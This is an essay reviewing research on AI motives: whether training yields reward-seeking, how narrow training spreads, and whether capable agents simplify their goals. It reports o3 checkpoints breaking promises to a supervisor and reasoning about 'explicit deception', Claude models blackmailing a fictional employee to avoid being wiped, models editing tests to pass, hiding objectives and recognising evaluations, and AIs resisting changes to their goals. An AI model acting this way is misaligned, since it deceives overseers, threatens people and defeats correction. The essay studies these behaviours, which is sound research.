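They had a language model write thousands of blog posts, memos and academic papers about an invented world. In this world, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of Python code, and users prefer another. For example, a programmer can build a list in a single expression, called a "comprehension", or add the items one by one in a loop. The researchers trained one copy of o3 on documents in which the grader likes comprehensions and users like loops, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

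gap = P(comprehension | grader likes comprehensions, users like loops) − P(comprehension | grader likes loops, users like comprehensions).

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the users, and close to zero if it favors neither.

The documents have to describe both parties, because when they described only one, models guessed what the other wanted. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law and started writing comprehensions.

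Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but models sometimes recognized this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. A model that reasons this way can look as though it cares about users even though its stated reason is to please graders.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, possibly because the original model already did.

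Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later training checkpoints of o3 more often followed the grader when it conflicted with users, with OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional EU law. The increase was large on some tasks and uncertain on others. When two of those other parties disagreed, training made comparatively little difference to which one o3 followed.

### A promise to a supervisor

Using the wrong kind of loop harms nobody, so Højmark and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that tests honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other set swaps these two preferences. The model then has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but the coding task turns out to be impossible without it.

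| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing made the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise about twice as high, and the late checkpoint's about 68 times as high. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

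For this model, in this kind of task, honesty seems to have been mostly a means to a good grade. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, so someone who saw only those cases might have counted honesty among its values. This result is the best evidence so far that training a real AI model can produce one aim that explains apparently separate values.

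The result has several limits. Even when the late checkpoint believed that the grader wanted the task finished at any cost, it kept its promise 13 percent of the time, so something else may also have influenced it. The early checkpoint's behavior depended much less on the grader, so a conclusion about one stage of training may not hold for another. This increase over training was seen in only one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property that a model has in a given setting, and suggest that the same model might think about graders when it writes code and about users' satisfaction when it chats.

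They also don't claim to have found a terminal goal, because a model that wanted high grades only to protect some other goal would get the same result on their test. Redwood Research adds that some motives close to reward-seeking are about as plausible or more so, and carry different risks. A model could also have learned to play a character who is good at exams, and follow the grader as part of that role.

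Another result from the study makes it less likely that the test detects only narrow habits. Redwood Research had trained two models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests, and both learned to cheat this way. Højmark and colleagues used their documents about loops and comprehensions, which never mention editing tests, to compare the models before and after this training. The average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 percentage points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

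Learning only to edit test files would not explain why a model gives more weight to the grader's preferences about loops, so the model seems to have learned something more general about satisfying graders. The effect was much smaller for Kimi, but Redwood's researchers had independently formed the impression that Kimi had learned less from the training.

The cheating models were experimental. The o3 checkpoints came from a real training run at OpenAI, but before any safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 would have behaved.

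### One change that spreads

Like a general tendency to satisfy graders, training on a narrow task can affect many behaviors at once. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave alarming answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

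In a comparison experiment, the user asked for flawed code to use in a computer security class. Training on the same code then did not make the model malicious. The model still learned to write the flaws, but in this context writing them didn't suggest anything bad about the assistant's character.

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona features control emergent misalignment*, looked for the cause inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many patterns, called features, that people can often interpret. One feature became more active after the bad training. In ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made a normal model behave badly, and weakening it made a corrupted model behave better. Training on a few hundred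 examples of good behavior also repaired a corrupted model.

So one internal factor can control behavior on many different subjects without being a goal. A drunk man may insult a waiter and lose his house keys because of the alcohol, but he does neither in order to achieve something. The toxic persona feature looks more like a sign of a certain kind of character, as one would expect if a language model plays personas learned from text. Its broad effects also suggest that a model's apparent motives are not independent, because changing one can change many others.

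Learning to cheat can similarly lead to other bad behavior. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic uses. The model learned to cheat, and it also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, it still cheated but did not become malicious elsewhere.

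This is hard to explain if reward was all that shaped the model's motives, because it cheated and earned its reward in both cases. The difference seems to come from what the cheating implied about the character who was doing it. (Højmark and colleagues describe the remedy as partial, since later work found that models trained this way can still generalize badly.)

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried ordinary safety training, with prompts like those in everyday chats. Afterward, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

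### Good character that stays in one setting

Anthropic had found the same problem in a model it released. In 2025, its researchers tested AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI that handles a company's email learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him.

This behavior need not be evidence of a hidden goal of survival. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the main cause was a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which it had no tools. When it faced a dramatic situation unlike those chats, it seems to have defaulted to acting like an AI in a story.

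Researchers tried several ways of reducing the misbehavior, mostly on experimental versions of Claude Sonnet 4. The obvious one, training the model on about 10,000 dilemmas very similar to the test in which the AI always behaves well, lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on replies in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3 percent, and training on a larger set of such replies lowered it to about 1 percent.

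They then tried much less similar examples, in which a human user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice. Claude isn't in danger and has nothing to do except talk. These examples worked as well as the largest set of near-copies, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. They also improved the model's behavior more on a broader assessment that wasn't based on these dilemmas.

Two more kinds of training carried over to new situations. One used documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act, and the other used stories about AIs that behave admirably. Together they lowered the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

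The result makes more sense if advising and acting draw on the same character, so that a model that learns to explain why blackmail is wrong becomes more like someone who wouldn't do it. Learning to give advice to other people would be unlikely to remove a fixed goal of survival. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal, since the rate of misbehavior went back up to 19 percent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution better.

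The AI's name mattered too. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had some other name than when it was called Claude. The network was the same in each case, so this fits the idea that training had improved one character and left others largely as they were. (A reward-seeker might also behave better under the name Claude, if it had learned that graders care how Claude behaves.)

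Training on the near-copies had another drawback. Anthropic released only two models trained on them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives a further reason to doubt Sonnet 4.5's good scores. The model scored 0 percent on Anthropic's tests for misalignment, but it had realized it was being tested.

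### How far alignment training carries over

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training on documents. A model trained on text about badly behaved AIs before the later stages of its training behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. On more realistic tests of chats and agents, it made no substantial difference whether the documents described good AIs or bad ones.

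This doesn't necessarily contradict Kutasov and colleagues, because both the documents and the training that followed were different. In Anthropic's experiment, the later reinforcement learning was meant to make the model harmless, so it may have strengthened what the documents had taught, while the reasoning training OpenAI used didn't reinforce its documents' lessons.

Even Anthropic has had mixed success. Lindsey (2026), who leads the company's interpretability work, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey does think character matters, having been one of the three researchers behind the persona selection model.

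If Claude had one well-defined character guiding everything it did, training that improved the character should have improved its behavior nearly everywhere. The training's poor generalization suggests that Claude has a looser collection of tendencies, each tied to certain kinds of situations, as shard theory would predict. Some of the variation could also be noise, like Sonnet 4's changing answers about being disconnected in the Hot Mess study.

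However, a reward-seeker could also behave well in some settings and not in others. Safety training might teach it that graders want honesty in chats without making it care about honesty, and it would then be honest only in chats. Højmark and colleagues raise this possibility and cite some support for it from a 2025 experiment, where training against scheming generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. So when good behavior fails to carry over, we can't tell from that alone whether a model has many local motives or one motive that it serves differently in different settings. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about the grader in each setting, as Højmark and colleagues did for coding.

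### What models say about themselves

Asking a model about its goals is easy and sometimes informative, but the answer depends on who the model thinks the question is about. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on the constitution, then asked them some questions in two forms. The answers fit the constitution better when they asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think?" Some of this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model.

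This shows that a model can know what Claude is supposed to value without fully answering as Claude, but not that the model is hiding a second set of values. Similarly, a new employee might describe her company's principles perfectly and her own more vaguely.

The model in the 2025 audit was a harder case because its creators had trained it not to reveal its objective. It concealed the objective when writing as the assistant, but when the researchers had it write the user's side of a conversation, it would describe the biases it was exploiting. The concealment was specific to the assistant character, and the network could draw on what it had learned about the biases when writing any character.

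Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning often reveals more than their answers to direct questions. One late o3 checkpoint considered a document about the leadership's love of honesty and worked out that the tests would fail if it promised not to use the tool and kept its promise. It decided to make the promise and use the tool anyway, which it described as "explicit deception".

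Such reasoning is useful evidence when it appears, but a model doesn't always write down its reasons for acting. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30 to 32 percent of their attempts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of attempts, they took such actions without mentioning a grader. The reasoning that did appear often didn't match the model's later actions.

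Models' written reasoning may also be becoming less useful as evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity to work out what it is computing, which could in principle reveal beliefs or motives that never appear in a model's output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which they tried on Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release.

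The method uses two copies of the model. The first receives a list of numbers representing the model's internal activity at some moment and turns it into a short English description. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to contain information about what the model was representing. The researchers used this method to find cases where Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it.

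They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, much as the four human teams had. The agents did better with the tool than with the alternatives, and could succeed even without the training data.

The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, though, and a description that is wrong in some respects might still help with the reconstruction. The newsletter *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june* describes the tool as useful for generating hypotheses that auditors then confirm in other ways, which seems the right way to use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with independent methods.

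Evidence that a model represents something doesn't show that the model wants it. Højmark and colleagues describe tests in which Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training. In around 5 percent of the sampled episodes, Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Such awareness doesn't establish that the model's goal was a high grade, since even an honest student knows that her teacher will mark her essay.

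To learn whether such a representation affects a model's choices, researchers have to change it and see whether the choices change. When Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader during training, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. So at least some of its behavior depended on that representation. The experiment doesn't show how much did, or whether Fable 5 wanted the grader's approval for its own sake. The honest student might also do worse if she forgot that there was a teacher, because she would no longer know what the essay was supposed to be about.

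## Whether variety lasts as agents become more capable

Tests of current models are evidence only about those models. A more capable successor might behave in less varied ways, or its behavior might stay varied and still produce a monotonous world.

An agent can behave in varied ways and still produce uniform results, like the wheat farmer, who does many kinds of work but produces only wheat. So anyone who expects a varied future because an AI's behavior is varied now has to show both that the behavior will stay varied and that its results will be varied.

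A more capable agent has more means to choose from, which can make its behavior more varied, but it can also remove the difficulties that made variety useful. The paperclip maker divided its time among steel, energy, research and trust because a shortage of any one limited what the others contributed. If it invented a machine that turned energy into everything else it needed, it would do best to spend all its time on energy.

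### Exploration and exploitation

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* describes a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It can't calculate in advance which cheesecake would be tastiest, so it has to try them. Given a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years using up one of them on every plausible kind of cheesecake, never eating exactly the same one twice. Once the expected improvements became negligible, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best kind it had found and eat that until the end of time. (Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a real superintelligence to want cheesecake. They expect the preferences of real AIs to be "wildly complex".)

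The eater has to balance exploration (trying things to learn how good they are) against exploitation (using the best thing it has found). Computer scientists often study this trade-off using a row of levers that pay out different amounts. They call this setup a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine.

Suppose the eater will eat 100 cakes. Each recipe has a fixed tastiness, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and eating one cake reveals it. If the eater tries k recipes and then repeats the best, its expected total is

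5k + (100 − k) × 10k / (k + 1).

The first term covers the trial cakes, which score 5 on average. In the second, 10k / (k + 1) is the expected tastiness of the best of k recipes. Eating the first recipe every time gives an expected total of 500, and so does trying a new recipe every time. Trying 13 recipes and then repeating the best gives about 873, the highest total a plan of this form can reach. (The eater could do slightly better by stopping early if it found a nearly perfect cake.)

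The best number of trials depends on how many cakes the agent will eat:

| Cakes in total | Recipes to try | Share of cakes spent on trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 140 | 1.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,413 | 0.14% |

An eater with more cakes tries more recipes but uses a smaller share of its cakes to try them. The eater with a million cakes would eat the same recipe at more than 99.8 percent of its meals. But it would not repeat a recipe in its first thousand meals, so someone who watched only those might reasonably conclude that it loved novelty.

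### Goals that would keep variety going

The cheesecake eater stops varying its meals because a recipe stays equally good over time, the thousandth cake counts as much as the first, and the eater doesn't mind repetition. Changing any of these conditions could keep its meals varied.

If something in the environment gave every recipe a new tastiness after each 100 cakes, the eater would face the same problem each time and try 13 recipes in every 100 cakes forever. Rivals can have this effect, as in hide-and-seek, where each team kept making the other's best strategy obsolete. An agent that controlled a billion galaxies might have no rivals left, and so might lose this source of variety.

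Diminishing returns for each kind of cake would also prevent uniformity. Suppose there are two recipes, with tastiness 10 and 8, and the total value of the cakes from each recipe is its tastiness times the square root of their number. Out of 100 cakes, the eater should choose 61 of the better kind and 39 of the other. The returns must diminish separately for each recipe. If they diminished only for cheesecake as a whole, the eater would value each additional cake less, but every cake would still be of the best kind.

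The agent could also want variety for its own sake. If each new recipe earned a bonus of 6 points, an untried cake would be worth 11 on average, more than the best possible repeat, so the eater would keep trying new recipes until it ran out. With a bonus of 3, an untried cake would be worth only 8 on average, and the eater would eventually find a recipe worth repeating.

AI researchers sometimes reward novelty. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) explains that agents that only exploit tend to get stuck with a mediocre strategy, and that rewards for novelty or diversity encourage them to try something new. *MS-TTRL* (2026) describes similar methods that reward language models for exploring a wider range of ways to solve a problem. Developers usually want this exploration because it leads to better solutions. A model that learned to explore only for that reason would stop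 when exploring no longer helped. But a model might also come to enjoy novelty for itself, as rats can come to press a lever out of habit.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent that doesn't start with a taste for novelty wouldn't adopt one. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. If somebody offered to make it want happiness instead, it could correctly predict that it would be glad of the change afterward, but it would refuse because it would also predict fewer cubes. For the same reason, an agent that wanted only to eat cheesecake would refuse to be given a dislike of repetition.

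### The argument that goals become simpler

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the cheesecake eater has a simple goal. In 2024, Ngo set out an argument that very capable AIs would end up with simple goals even if nobody intended it. He was trying to put some of Yudkowsky's ideas into terms that made sense to him, and he didn't claim to endorse the result. The argument has three premises.

The first premise is that greater intelligence requires an agent to compress its representations, the ways it stores what it knows. Intelligence is partly the ability to find patterns. An agent that notices a picture shows a cat can store "cat" and a few details instead of every dot, and a physicist can replace a long table of planetary positions with a law.

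The second premise is that the simplest goals are ones an agent can evaluate by scoring small pieces of the world separately and adding up the scores, with no narrow limits on where the goal applies. An agent can count tiny squiggles in each speck of space without looking at the neighboring specks. It can't evaluate freedom or justice this way, because they depend on relationships among many people and institutions. Limits add complexity because a goal about "this room" has to specify whether the room includes the doorway and the cupboard.

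Premise three is that AIs will move toward such goals as they become more intelligent. One objection is that training would penalize an AI that started making squiggles. Ngo replies that an AI that understood its situation might behave well to protect its goals from training. Its behavior would then depend very little on what those goals were, and a general pressure toward simple representations could simplify them without anyone noticing.

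Ngo calls this process "value systematization". An agent comes to see its existing values as approximations to, or special cases of, some simpler value. For example, a person who cares about honesty, dignity and kindness might decide that they all matter only because they make people happy. She would behave much as before on most days, but she might now drug people without their consent if that would make them happier.

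Ngo's main example is utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize welfare. Some utilitarians define welfare with a list of good things, such as friendship and knowledge. Others count only the satisfaction of preferences, and hedonic utilitarians count only pleasure. At the extreme, a few talk about filling the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Ngo points out that this would resemble filling it with squiggles.

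Ngo also says that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism correlates strongly with intelligence, which he finds somewhat worrying. This is weak evidence. Readers pointed out that hedonic utilitarianism is a minority view among philosophers, and that people who hold it still listen to complicated music and raise families. Ngo agrees that most of them aren't fully committed to it, but finds it striking that they care about hedonium at all.

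Ngo says the argument works as well for an AI with many goals as for an AI with one, since it addresses why some of the AI's goals would be to fill the universe with squiggles.

### Whether compression preserves a goal

Several readers objected that compression is supposed to preserve what it compresses. One of them imagined an AI that can choose a number from 1 to 10 and wants it to be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. A smarter version of the AI notices that these are the even numbers, which shortens its description of the goal without changing what it wants.

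Ngo replies that some goals don't survive a better understanding of the world. Someone who believes the Earth is flat might want to reach its edge. When he learns that it is round, he could keep his goal only by imagining an elaborate world that has an edge. He is more likely to replace it with a goal that makes sense, such as going to the poles or into space. Even a goal about air becomes awkward for someone who learns that air is a mixture of gases, because he has to decide how much their proportions can vary.

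The number example supports Ngo's argument a little. The list and the rule "even numbers" pick out the same numbers from 1 to 10, but if the AI can later choose from 1 to 100, the rule allows 12 and the list doesn't. Compression can therefore preserve a goal in every familiar case and still change what an agent does in new ones. The new goal need not be a squiggle, though. An AI with a good grasp of human concepts might compress its values into something like "what these people would approve of", which is short to state and leads to very varied results.

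Another reader pointed out that smarter animals seem to have more complicated goals. A dog wants more things than a single-celled paramecium does, and the mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people can't understand. A smarter mind might represent each thing more compactly, but it also represents many more things.

Ngo largely accommodates this in a follow-up, accepting that a mind needs knowledge it can use quickly. A park ranger who learns the theory of evolution could in principle forget some facts about animals and work them out again, but that would be foolish. The theory organizes her knowledge without reducing how much she knows. He therefore replaces his first premise with the claim that intelligence makes representations more systematic, with simple principles at the top and many details below them.

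This premise is more plausible than the original, but it supports a weaker conclusion. An agent with systematic goals might have one principle at the top and thousands of particular attachments underneath. Whether that variety lasts depends on whether the agent would give up an attachment that conflicted with the principle. The utilitarian who would drug people gives up the attachment, while many others conclude from the same example that the principle must be flawed.

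Ngo thinks agents will face pressure to systematize their goals, because an agent with many conflicting goals and no procedure for settling conflicts will struggle to act coherently. That is a good reason for an agent to have a procedure, but the procedure could be a set of exchange rates among a hundred goals, which would make the agent coherent without making it want fewer things.

### Why an agent might keep complicated goals

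The objection Ngo takes most seriously is that AIs would try to stop their goals from changing, as Omohundro's chess robot would, and might even give up some capability to do so.

The titanium-cube example supports this objection. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a mind with 200 strange wants, including an alien sort of symmetry and code that uses memory elegantly. It would refuse to become a happiness-seeker because that would leave fewer resources for those wants. By the same reasoning, it should refuse to give up 199 of them, unless it wanted simplicity more.

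Some current models already reason about how training might change them. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned, without prompting, that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely later. In their examples, the model seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. An agent can only resist changes that it notices, so a model would need to anticipate how training might change it in order to keep complicated goals, but it could use the same ability to protect a simple one.

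Yudkowsky himself doesn't insist on simple goals. When a reader of Ngo's argument asked him how likely a misaligned superintelligence would be to care mainly about tiny squiggles, he suggested odds of about 1 to 3, or one chance in four. He added that this might be off by one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. Two orders of magnitude in the odds would allow any probability from about 0.3 percent to 97 percent, so the estimate is not very informative.

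His reason for expecting small things is separate from Ngo's argument about compression. If each object of the right kind scores one point, an agent gets the most points from a given amount of matter by making the smallest objects that still count. So even a goal with a fairly complicated description could lead to vast numbers of tiny copies.

Yudkowsky also said it wouldn't shock him if AIs' goals ended up far more complicated than human ones. Training might create preferences much faster than evolution did, and a significant fraction might survive when the AI reflected on them, though he thinks the second step is much less likely than the first. Alternatively, odd details might appear when the AI first began to reflect on its goals and then become permanent.

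### Whether complexity is a way of coping with limitations

Mowshowitz gives a different reason to expect agents to become simpler. He agrees that current AIs are best understood as psychologically complex, but he thinks this complexity is a way of dealing with limitations. In his view, a sufficiently advanced AI would leave it behind and act more or less optimally. He says the same happens with humans who become advanced enough in a particular field.

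Methods do seem to vary less as agents become more capable. A beginner at poker plays some hands out of boredom and others out of pride, while an excellent player follows the odds much more closely. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* similarly suggests that an AI with a drive to investigate might replace it with a calculation of how useful the information would be, which would serve the same purpose without distracting the AI with useless puzzles.

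The argument is less convincing about goals. Poker players come to play alike as they improve because the game gives them all the same goal, which is to win chips. An excellent player still cares about her children and her garden, and people who get better at looking after children don't usually want fewer things for them. An AI that used curiosity only as a tool would replace it with something that worked better, but one that valued finding things out for its own sake would lose something it wanted by doing so. So whether a more capable AI would keep its curiosity depends on whether the curiosity was a means or an end, and its present behavior may not show which.

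Even optimal behavior needn't be narrow, since a simple goal can require bluffing, negotiation and research. And however capable an AI becomes, it will still have limited time to think, and it may have to deal with other AIs that are as clever as it is.

### What varied training favors

These arguments mostly concern what an agent would do to its own goals, but training may simplify those goals before the agent can influence them.

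In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen argues that training may favor a single goal that applies in every situation, because a widely useful pattern of thought gets reinforced more often, as in Turner's example of mazes and sonnets. Wanting a high reward is one such goal. An AI might instead want each action to be reinforced, or want developers to select and deploy it. Mallen calls all these AIs "fitness-seekers" because they want whatever makes training preserve them, or something close to it.

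An AI that sought a high score only to protect some distant goal would have a single widely applicable goal too. But it would also need to keep checking that a high score still served the distant goal. It might gradually lose this check, as the factory robot did, and come to want the score for its own sake.

The main alternative is what Mallen calls a "kludge", a collection of narrower motives that together earn just as much reward. He says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, and he doesn't expect AIs to have clear-cut versions of these motives.

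Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has begun to study these pressures mathematically. Its paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training will favor strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

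A small example shows why the fixed amount of computation matters. Suppose training consists of 1,000 rewarded attempts, and each adds one point to every tendency that took part in it. A habit that suits one kind of task starts 900 points ahead of a general tendency to work out what the grader wants. If the attempts are spread evenly over different kinds of task, the final strengths are:

| Kinds of task | Each task-specific habit | General tendency |
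|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 910 | 1,000 |

With one kind of task, the habit stays far ahead of the general tendency, but with a hundred, each habit gets so little practice that the general tendency overtakes it. *Physics of RL* reports a similar result in a more careful toy model, where reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough. When starting probability and variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary beyond which reward-seeking dominates is roughly a straight line, so multiplying the variety by some factor can offset cutting the starting probability by another.

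My example assumes that thoughts about the grader contribute to every success, which may be false. Reward-seeking also isn't the only thing that generalizes. Arithmetic helps with many tasks, as one reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out, and so do patience and checking one's work. Varied training might therefore leave a model with a dozen general tendencies instead of one goal.

Training can also strengthen traits that don't help at all. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how selection changes a population:

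change in average trait = covariance(fitness, trait) / average fitness + change in transmission.

Suppose half of a model's answers to arithmetic problems begin with a greeting. Greetings don't improve accuracy, but by coincidence the answers with them are right 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. If training made each kind of answer more common in proportion to its success rate, the share with greetings would rise from 50 to 60 percent after one round and to 69 percent after two.

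The researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked patterns in its internal activity over 20 steps. The sign of a pattern's initial correlation with reward helped predict the direction in which selection moved it, though the size and course of the change varied. This gives some reason to doubt that training removes patterns that merely accompany success. But a greeting that accompanies correct arithmetic may not accompany correct code, so varied training should remove some of these patterns and keep those that accompany success on every task.

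Evidence from larger models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that later checkpoints of o3 followed the grader more, as one would expect from the argument about general strategies. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, didn't find this effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. This attempted replication was one person's course project, and the two models were trained differently, so it doesn't refute the earlier result. But it does suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model follow its grader more. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that the misbehavior of current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking but is "still somewhat incoherent".

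If a model did become a pure reward-seeker, its behavior would stay varied as long as its tasks did. It would write poems when graders scored poems and proofs when they scored proofs. But if it gained control of the score, it could set the score to the maximum, and it would then have no reason to write either.

### Consistent preferences

Another way to look for simplification is to ask models what they prefer. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and checked how well a single utility function explained the choices. Larger models chose more decisively and consistently. One kind of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, since 2 of the 8 possible patterns are cycles, but the rate for the largest models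 was below 1 percent.

Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticized the method later that year. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others, but they had made the model choose one option or the other. When the critics let it say it was indifferent, its apparent preferences changed greatly. A forced choice can make a slight leaning, or a habit of favoring certain words, look like a firm value.

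The Hot Mess study also found no simple trend toward greater consistency as models get larger, though it measured errors on tasks, not preferences between outcomes. A model could rank 500 outcomes in the same order every time and still fail unpredictably when it tried to bring one about.

Even perfectly consistent preferences need not be simple. A model with a separate value for each of the 500 outcomes would never contradict itself, and neither would one that ranked them all by the number of paperclips. To tell these models apart, researchers would have to test whether a short rule predicted each model's choices about outcomes that weren't on the list.
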